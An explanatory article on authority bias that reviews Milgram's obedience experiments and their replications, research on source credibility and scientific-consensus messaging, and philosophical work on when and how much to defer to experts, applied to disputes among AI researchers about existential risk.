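# Authority bias and how much to defer to prominent AI researchers

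## What is authority bias, and what did Milgram's experiments show?

Authority bias is the tendency to give an authority's view or order more weight than its reliability on the question warrants. A patient who trusts a cardiologist about a heart drug shows no bias if cardiologists are usually right about heart drugs, but does show it by trusting the cardiologist just as firmly about the housing market. Identifying authority bias therefore requires knowing how reliable the expert is on the question, as well as that someone listened to them.

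Writers use the term "authority bias" for both obedience and deference. Obedience is doing what an authority orders, whether or not one believes the authority is right, as when a soldier carries out an order he thinks foolish. Deference is moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, not because of their arguments, as when a reader accepts a claim about neutrinos because a physicist made it. The usual evidence for authority bias comes from the shock experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s, which tested obedience. Disputes about AI experts concern deference, including disputes over what to make of winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) who disagree about the dangers of AI.

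Psychologists often define obedience more narrowly still. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists four elements: a legitimate authority, a demand the person sees as immoral, a conflict the person feels, and a resolution of that conflict in the authority's favour. This definition doesn't require the person to believe that the authority is correct.

### The Yale procedure

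*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they thought was a study of memory. He paid each man $4.50, which he kept whatever happened after he arrived. Each man met an "experimenter" in a grey technician's coat, played by a high school biology teacher, and an apparent fellow volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who was working for Milgram. The two men drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always became the teacher.

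The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair, fixed an electrode to his wrist and said the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage. The teacher sat in the next room at a generator with 30 switches, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with only "XXX" on the last two switches. The teacher received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. He had to test the learner on word pairs and give a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner received no shocks during the test and gave about three wrong answers for each right one.

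When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he told the teacher that the experiment required him to continue, then that it was "absolutely essential", and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused was free to stop, and the experimenter could not punish him.

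In this version the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent. The experimenter told teachers to count silence as a wrong answer. The screams and the heart complaint that most people associate with the study belong to other versions. All 40 men went as far as 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine stopped between 315 and 375, and 26, or 65%, went all the way to 450. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how many would reach 450 volts, and their average guess was 1.2%.

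Few of the men did this calmly. They sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their skin. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to halt one session because a man had such a violent seizure. Many voiced deep disapproval, and some called the procedure stupid and senseless while they went on pressing switches. This matters more for the question of belief than the headline figure does, because it shows that people can obey an order without deferring to the judgment behind it.

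### How far obedience depended on the situation

Milgram ran 23 conditions, and the famous obedience rate of about two thirds comes from only a few of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 conditions and found that 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, went to the maximum of 450 volts. They left out two small conditions in which going that far would have meant defying the experimenter, and all 40 participants in those conditions obeyed him by stopping.

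| Condition | What changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trigger position | Participant reads the words; someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| No feedback | The 1963 version | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Coronary trouble | Learner mentions a heart problem and later protests about it | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Women | All participants are women | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Teacher in charge | Experimenter leaves; an apparent fellow volunteer sets the shocks | 11 of 20 (55%) |
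| Bridgeport | Dingy office in an industrial town, no Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Touch | Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| No experimenter | Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Good/bad experimenter | Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Intimate relationships | Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
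| Group pressure to disobey | Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Carte blanche | Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The pooled rate averages whatever conditions Milgram happened to run, so it doesn't estimate how obedient people are in general. The variation between conditions is more informative. *Meta-Milgram* coded the conditions on 14 features and tested them together in a regression, and eight independently predicted obedience. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered people to escalate the shocks. When he left the shock level open, 12% of people reached 450 volts, compared with 49% in the other conditions.

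Prestige affected obedience much less than one might expect. Moving the experiment from Yale to Bridgeport made no statistically reliable difference. When an ordinary volunteer took over the experimenter's role, more than half the participants still continued to the end. The regression linked illegitimate authorities with slightly higher obedience, though Nick Haslam and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of overlapping conditions. Samples of 20 or 40 are weak evidence on their own. But if participants had been giving too much weight to scientific expertise, removing it should have changed their behaviour a lot, and there is little sign of that in the data.

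### Would people still do it?

Ethics rules now forbid a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, the point in the heart-trouble version at which participants first heard the learner protest aloud. He chose that point because, in Milgram's data, people who went past it usually continued to the end. Of the 40 people in that version, 33 (82.5%) were willing to go past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to 450 volts.

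Burger tested 70 adults. In the basic condition, 70% were willing to go on. FORRT's open textbook *Obedience to Authority* compares this with Milgram's 82.5%. If the 79% also applied to Burger's participants, about 55% of them would have reached the top switch, but his procedure could not test this because it ended at 150 volts.

Burger also had some participants watch a confederate refuse to continue. He expected this to make refusal easier, but they obeyed as often as the others. In Milgram's group-pressure experiment, by contrast, obedience fell to 10%. The two findings may not conflict, because Milgram used two defiant teachers to Burger's one and let the shocks go 300 volts higher, which gave participants more chances to follow the teachers' example. Still, the findings make it unsafe to conclude that a single dissenter is enough to reduce obedience.

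Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram in the original research, called Burger's design "obedience lite". He objected that the shortened session leaves out the later part, when participants were under the most strain and in the most severe conflict with the experimenter. The psychologist Arthur Miller welcomed the method but cautioned that the differences in procedure make exact comparison with Milgram difficult. Both points are reasonable. Burger's study is good evidence that most people will still begin to hurt a stranger when told to, but it is indirect evidence about how many would continue to the end.

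*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), a Polish study with the same stopping point, reported obedience about as high as Milgram's. Its sample was 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), and 90% pressed the last of ten buttons, at 150 volts. Refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but there were only about eight in total, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion from that. Newshub (2017) gave the absence of screaming as one possible reason the rate exceeded Milgram's.

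In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, two members of the team, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), later had half of their 80 participants teach the learner for about eight minutes before testing him. Among those who only tested him, 90% went to 150 volts, the same percentage as before, compared with 77.5% of those who taught him first. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to use significantly more prods on the participants who had taught.

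### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

The Australian writer Gina Perry spent four years on the Milgram archive at Yale and listened to about 140 recordings of the sessions. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), she argued that the published account does not match the recordings. She reported that the experimenter often improvised pressure well beyond the four prods, and that many participants doubted the learner was really suffering. If she is right, some participants counted as obedient were arguing with an experimenter far more persistent than the paper describes, and others were playing along with what they believed was an act.

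Perry, Brannigan and colleagues later quantified the second point in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). They reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared participants' beliefs about whether they were causing pain with the shocks they gave. In 18 of 23 variations, the people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Perry told PsyPost that obedience rested on "commonsense judgements" by people who found the scenario convincing to varying degrees, and was not automatic.

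Chance alone would rarely produce an 18 to 5 split. But a count of variations doesn't show how large the gaps were, and participants reported their beliefs after the experiment, when a man who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to claim he hadn't believed the shocks were real.

The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris gave the opposing view in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They also reanalysed Milgram's data, and found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, with very similar levels of belief among those who obeyed and those who disobeyed. They add that people who thought the experiment was a sham would hardly have been so upset. They count 20 replications around the world, some quite unlike the original. In one, participants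 followed orders to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant until the applicant failed a test.

The two analyses can both be right. Full believers may have stopped somewhat earlier on average even if most people who obeyed believed the shocks were real. Disbelief would then explain only part of the obedience Milgram recorded. The 2017 Polish study is consistent with this. All but one of its 80 participants said they thought the punishments were painful, and nine in ten continued anyway, though only to 150 volts.

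### Why did they go on?

Milgram attributed obedience to an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's will and no longer feels responsible for his actions. His data give this explanation mixed support. When he later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

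The main rival account is engaged followership, proposed by the psychologists Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam, the first author of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher. They argue that people helped the experimenter because they identified with the scientific project and thought it worthwhile, and stopped when they came to identify more with the learner. Part of their evidence comes from how people responded to the experimenter's four prods. The first three, which are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, usually worked. The fourth is the only plain order, and everyone who received it refused. If people were merely following orders, the fourth prod should have worked better than the others.

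The other part is what participants wrote afterwards. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, examined feedback from 659 of them, which Milgram's staff had transcribed onto cards now in the Yale archive. They thought that what most needed explaining was how pleased many people were to have taken part. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, later ran experiments in which they gave people an unpleasant online task and described it as either neuroscience or social science. People persisted longer for neuroscience in two studies, but not in a third.

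The evidence from the prods is weaker than it appears. Participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the first three, so the order was tried only on the people least likely to continue. Grzyb and Dolinski raise a separate objection, that "no other choice" contradicted an earlier promise that participants could withdraw at any time. (Milgram's 1963 paper reports a narrower promise, that participants could keep the money no matter what happened.) Grzyb and Dolinski also cite a study in which obedience was just as high when the researchers presented the session as a commercial marketing test, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that participants obeyed out of devotion to science.

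The feedback is also hard to interpret, because people wrote it after learning that nobody had been hurt and may have been defending their self-respect. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews that Milgram's staff recorded right after the sessions. As Jarrett (2017) reported in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, they found that obedient participants most often justified their actions by saying that the learner was not really being harmed.

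The newest evidence from the tapes is also hard to reconcile with the view that participants were committed assistants. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy published it in *Political Psychology* in 2026, and Petrova (2026) describes it in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. Kaposi and Sumeghy checked every shock in 136 complete recordings, from four conditions close to the standard one, against the experimenter's five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer. Every fully obedient participant broke the procedure at least once. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for participants who eventually refused, measured only while they were still complying.

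In the obedient sessions, the most frequent violation of the procedure was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner could not have heard the question, so he was certain to get it "wrong", which made the exercise worthless as a memory test. The experimenter seldom corrected anybody. Kaposi and Sumeghy infer that the sessions had stopped functioning as a scientific experiment and that the experimenter's silence worked as a kind of coercion.

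Some of the gap between the two groups may exist because obedient participants, by definition, spent more time in the later part of the session. Violations were rare early on and rose sharply once the protests grew louder. Listeners also can't tell from a recording whether a participant was panicked or indifferent. But no obedient participant ran the memory test properly, which is evidence against the idea that they kept going because they cared about the science.

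A third explanation is that people kept going to avoid a confrontation. Stopping meant telling the experimenter to his face that he was doing something wrong, and many people will put up with a great deal to avoid that. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison across Milgram's conditions that is consistent with this. An average of 11% of people went to the end when they could stop without a confrontation, compared with 55% when they could not.

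### What survives, and what it has to do with belief

Milgram's basic observation has held up. In the right setting, a large share of ordinary people will do something they think is wrong because a person in charge keeps telling them to, and modest changes to the setting can take that share from nearly everyone to almost no one. But the 65% obedience rate should not be read as a constant of human nature. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review from July 2026, accepts that the studies show the influence of the situation, but cites archival work suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure in advance until it yielded high compliance.

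Very little of this concerns authority bias in belief. Milgram measured obedience by the highest switch a person pressed. He had no benchmark for how much trust the experimenter deserved, so we can't say that anyone trusted the experimenter too much. If fear of making a scene explains much of the obedience, that fear has no obvious counterpart when someone reads an expert's opinion at home, because they can disagree without offending anyone.

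Participants did have to take one expert claim on trust, which was that the shocks would do no lasting damage. Many participants who obeyed said afterwards that they had thought the learner was safe. Some may have deferred to the experimenter, who was right on this point because there were no shocks. Others may have realized that the shocks were fake, which is close to the opposite of deference. Milgram did not set out to separate these two explanations. To do so, he would have had to give different participants the same assurance from people with different credentials, and ask each participant whether they believed it.

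## How do expert sources change what people believe?

Ten years before Milgram, two other Yale psychologists, Hovland and Weiss, tested how a source's credentials affect what people believe. Their paper, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), is about source credibility, meaning how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be.

The participants were students in a Yale history course. They first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed out booklets of four short articles on current controversies, each with its supposed source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of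 the class rated as trustworthy. Others saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated as trustworthy.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Right after reading, the net share of cases in which students moved towards an article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned the facts equally well from both, so the difference was in how readily they accepted what they read. The effect depended heavily on the topic. Oppenheimer moved a net 36% of his readers and *Pravda* none, but a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine on the future of cinemas.

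Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points to about 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

A student who trusted Oppenheimer over *Pravda* on submarines was probably right to, so the immediate gap is not evidence of authority bias. The result a month later looks more like a mistake, but in the opposite direction, because by then the students were giving the source too little weight. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it can't show whether the trusted names increased persuasion or the distrusted ones reduced it.

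### Weighing the arguments or relying on the name

Later research examined when people pay attention to the source. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, distinguished two routes to persuasion. People change their minds by thinking through the arguments on the central route, while on the peripheral route they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or likability, and can reach a view without examining the arguments.

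To test this, they played 145 University of Missouri students a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told half the students that the change might come the next year, and half that it might come in ten years, when it could not affect them. They attributed the proposal either to a local high school class or to a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor. The recording gave either eight strong arguments (such as evidence that scores had improved at other universities) or eight weak ones (such as that a friend of the author had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious job).

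| When the exam might start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The scores are attitudes to the exam in standardised units, and students who heard no recording scored −0.18. Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments raised scores by about 1.1 units more than weak ones, while the expert source added about 0.1. Among students with nothing at stake, better arguments added about 0.3 and the expert source about 0.7. With about 18 students in each group, the individual scores are rough, but the differences in both effects between students with and without a stake were statistically significant.

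The students also rated the speaker's qualifications on an 11-point scale, where the commission scored 6.8 and the high school class 5.7. The quality of the arguments made a bigger difference, with the speaker rated 7.6 when the arguments were strong and 4.9 when they were weak. These students used the arguments to judge the speaker's expertise at least as much as they used the speaker's expertise to judge the arguments.

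People may rely on experts even when a question matters to them. Petty and colleagues expected people to take the central route when they are both motivated and able to evaluate the arguments. Their experiment varied only motivation, using arguments about exams, which any student can judge. Someone who cares a great deal about whether AI is dangerous but can't follow the technical dispute may still have to go by who is speaking.

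In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) gave 1,435 people articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. Readers accepted the message more when the article explained how scientists had reached their conclusions than when it relied mainly on expert authority. The explanation did not increase support for climate policy, however.

### The gateway belief model

A single expert may hold unusual views, so campaigners often cite the agreement of a whole field instead. A consensus message gives the share of experts who agree on a claim. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. According to the gateway belief model, such a message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree, the higher estimate shifts their own beliefs and worries, and those shifts increase their support for action.

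van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Before the experiment, participants thought on average that 67% of climate scientists agreed. A consensus message raised this estimate by 12.8 points relative to a control group. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with a rise of 0.15 points in the belief that humans are the cause, on a scale of 0 to 100. A 12.8-point rise therefore adds about two points to that belief.

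Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs, and it affects their worry and support for action even less. In a much larger replication, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019, *The Gateway Belief Model*) randomly assigned 6,301 Americans to read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change or to do a word-sorting task. Perceived agreement rose by 16.8 points in the first group and 0.6 in the second, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations for the belief that humans are the cause, 0.11 for worry, and 0.09 for support for action, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

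Results outside the United States are similar. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied 10,527 people and found that the consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations. It moved people's own beliefs by 0.10 standard deviations or less and had no direct effect on support for action.

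The later links in the chain are also harder to establish than the first. Researchers randomise who reads the message but not who becomes more worried, so the evidence that worry leads to policy support is correlational. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of consensus messages and support for vaccination, found that the messages raised perceived agreement by about ten points, but it found no causal evidence that perceived agreement affects support.

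### Why political sceptics respond inconsistently

In both American experiments, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did after seeing a consensus message. This suggests that people who distrust climate science don't simply reject such messages. However, conservatives started with lower estimates (62% against 76% in the larger study), which gave them more room to move, and the message did not reliably change their own beliefs about the climate more than it changed liberals' beliefs.

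Other experiments had different results. Većkalov and colleagues list studies in which the effect on conservatives was smaller than on other groups, about the same, larger, or in the wrong direction. The usual example of a backfire is an experiment by Cook and Lewandowsky. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*, it found that consensus information raised perceived agreement but risked polarising Americans who strongly favour free markets. But backfires on this scale seem to be rare, and the most recent meta-analyses found that political ideology made no overall difference.

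The inconsistency may arise partly because agreement is also evidence about the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) point out that near-unanimity could mean that climate scientists are skilled enough to have found the truth, or that they are biased and would say the same thing whatever the evidence. If an unbiased scientist gets the answer right nine times in ten, and no scientist is biased, each is nine times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. If eight in ten would endorse the claim regardless, that ratio falls to about 1.2, and even very high agreement is weak evidence. Two people can therefore react differently to the same 97% agreement without either reasoning badly from what they already believe about scientists.

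The study surveyed 2,545 Americans, of whom 847 received no information beyond the level of consensus. This group imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed, and said what they would believe in each case. On average, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points. Higher agreement also made the scientists seem more skilled and, to a slightly lesser extent, more biased. For 26% of people, the estimated effect on belief was negative.

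Changes in how people saw the scientists explained more of the variation in their responses than demographics and general trust in university scientists did, though neither explained much. Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45% of the effect occurred through these perceptions in this sample, but 40% and 9% in two others, so the share is uncertain. They also showed that the perceptions can change. Adding a paragraph on the long history of climate science to the consensus figures raised belief by about another 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

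### What researchers have tested on AI

The closest test of the gateway model on AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments on messages about AI's benefits. The consensus messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, but only indirectly, by raising perceived scientific agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. These results are a poor guide to how people would respond to a message about extinction, because the messages tested encouraged hope about useful AI.

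Two other experiments varied who delivered a message and found that the messenger hardly mattered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's expectations by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The good news raised them by about 20 points from either. The messenger significantly affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

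In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that a human policy expert had written it, others that an expert AI model had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The human expert label raised support by about one point more than no label did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

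Expertise may still have influenced people in both experiments, because the messages themselves drew on it. The journalist in the first experiment was reporting scientists' findings. In the second, the researchers had the AI use expert endorsement as one of its persuasive techniques, so even readers who saw no label read appeals to experts. Neither experiment tested a famous name, and an anonymous "policy expert" has much less standing than a Turing Award winner.

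Public trust in AI scientists is also fairly low. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of US adults from 2023 to 2025 for the Annenberg Public Policy Center. AI scientists averaged 2.97 on a five-point scale of trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, but 31% for climate scientists.

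The main complaint was that AI research creates unintended consequences. Someone who thinks this might discount an AI scientist's reassurances but still believe a warning. The survey questions were about AI scientists as a group, so the results can't show whether people treat their warnings and reassurances differently.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people's views of this risk changed after they heard a prominent advocate. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, answered objections from a moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human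 extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

Everyone in the hall heard the same arguments from the same man, so the survey can't separate the effect of his standing from the effect of what he said. The survey also had no control group to show how much answers would have changed anyway, or how many people raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to.

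Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs. Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, or because they were less able to judge the arguments and so relied more on the speaker. Testing these explanations would take an experiment similar to the Missouri one, with randomly chosen groups hearing strong or weak arguments from a speaker introduced as either a leading researcher or an interested amateur.

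### Would a consensus message work for AI existential risk?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of a consensus message about AI existential risk. The climate results may not apply, because the 97% message works by correcting people's underestimate of scientific agreement. Where experts are divided, an accurate figure may be lower than people already assume, and people also lower their estimates when they are given a low figure. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, a message reporting high agreement raised people's average estimate of agreement from 79% to 92%, and one reporting relatively low agreement reduced it from 79% to 67%.

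Opponents can also answer a consensus message by citing their own experts. Van der Linden and colleagues note that consensus messages persuade less when contested, and on AI risk each side can name eminent researchers. Disagreement may also make the experts less credible. In the survey by Orchinik and colleagues, people rated climate scientists as less skilled when they imagined the scientists agreeing less, so people who learn that AI researchers are split may trust all of them a little less.

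It is also hard to say what AI researchers would be agreeing on. Climate scientists can endorse or reject the claim that humans are warming the planet, but AI researchers who discuss extinction usually give probabilities, and one who says 5% and another who says 50% might both agree that the risk is serious. A message reporting that agreement could be accurate and persuasive but would tell the audience very little about how large the risk is.

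## When is it reasonable to defer to an expert, and how much?

Most people believe far more than they could ever check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave examples of things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he also suspected that he might never understand the case for relativity.

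Hardwig argued that believing something on an expert's word can be rational, because a person can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. A layperson may know that physicists have studied a question long and systematically without being able to follow their work. If beliefs held on this basis were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. He concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. But a chain of trust, such as a patient trusting a doctor who trusts a textbook, must end with someone who has the evidence, such as the researchers who ran the trials.

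Hardwig held that laypeople cannot rationally reject the view of someone they accept as an expert. Under the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's "Preemption View", quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), people who learn what an authority believes should stop counting their own reasoning on the question as evidence. Neither position helps much when experts disagree. Hardwig said only that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not make the diagnosis himself.

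### Choosing between rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, the experts' credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices usually can't check technical claims, but they can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

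Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since a university certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that its examiners accept. If a whole field shares a bias, its credentials won't reveal it. Financial interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies testing more promising drugs could explain some of that gap, but a novice would still be right to take the funding into account.

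Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. He argued that novices can use them without being experts themselves, because claims can become easier to check with time. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. This works less well for AI existential risk, because nobody can wait for the main prediction to come true before deciding whom to trust. People have to judge experts on related predictions instead.

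*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 critique of Goldman's approach, accepts that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, and doubts that they can do so by judging the experts' reliability. If they can do neither, the reasonable response to an evenly matched dispute may be to stay unsure.

### How much does agreement add?

Counting the experts on each side can mislead. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

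He showed this with Bayes' rule, which measures the strength of evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose an expert endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine. Now suppose a colleague repeats 80% of what she says, whether or not it is true. His agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or one, which leaves them unchanged. If he instead checks her reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when she is right but only 30% when she is wrong, his agreement triples the odds. A claim that started at even odds is then 96% likely, compared with 90% on her word alone.

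Real experts are usually neither pure followers nor fully independent. They read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. Suppose that n experts each estimate some quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

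With a correlation of 0.5, 100 experts count as 100/50.5, or about two, independent experts. Adding more barely helps, because at that correlation the number can never exceed two. At a correlation of 0.1, the same 100 experts count as about nine. The formula does not account for a bias that all the experts share, which averaging cannot remove.

### When is an argument from authority a fallacy?

An argument from authority holds that a claim is probably true because an expert asserts it. Logic textbooks long listed it as a fallacy. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) reports that later research found many such arguments reasonable but defeasible, meaning that they support a conclusion but further information can defeat them.

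*Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) sets out six critical questions that Walton proposed for testing appeals to expert authority. The table applies these questions to an advertisement in which a cardiologist recommends a supplement for preventing heart attacks.

| Question | Applied to the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is she as an expert? | Does she have a good record in treating or researching heart disease? |
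| Field: is the claim in her field? | Does she know about supplements as well as hearts? |
| Opinion: what exactly did she say? | Did she say it prevents heart attacks, or that it might lower cholesterol? |
| Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable? | Is the manufacturer paying her? |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | What do other cardiologists recommend? |
| Backup evidence: what is the claim based on? | Has anyone run a trial? |

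The argument gives good but not conclusive support when these questions have satisfactory answers. It becomes a fallacy when someone uses an expert's standing to stop people from asking the questions. Walton notes that a halo surrounds experts' statements, so a clever speaker can make anyone who questions them look presumptuous. A more ordinary failure is to cite "experts" without naming any, which makes most of the questions impossible to answer.

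The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks even this is too generous. He argues that arguments from expert opinion are weak because experts' judgments under uncertainty are only slightly more accurate than chance. In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "an expert says so, therefore it is so" and left out the other premises that the critical questions test. This reply is fair for cardiologists, who can learn from many past patients. Mizrahi's evidence is more troubling for forecasts about new technology, where even a well-qualified, honest expert may have had little chance to learn from mistakes.

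### Putting a number on deference

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of some disaster, an expert says 50%, and the reader gives the expert's estimate a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to take a weighted average: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%.

Another method averages the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. For the same two people and weights, the weighted average of the log-odds corresponds to odds of about 1 to 7.9, or 11%, which is much lower than the previous answer.

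Averaging probabilities suits a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the expert's estimate is the right one to use and a 70% chance that their own is. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to estimates close to 0% or 100%. In the first case, this moves the average closer to the reader's 5%, but it would move the average closer to the expert's estimate if the expert were extremely confident.

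| Expert's estimate | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| 99% | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| 99.9% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
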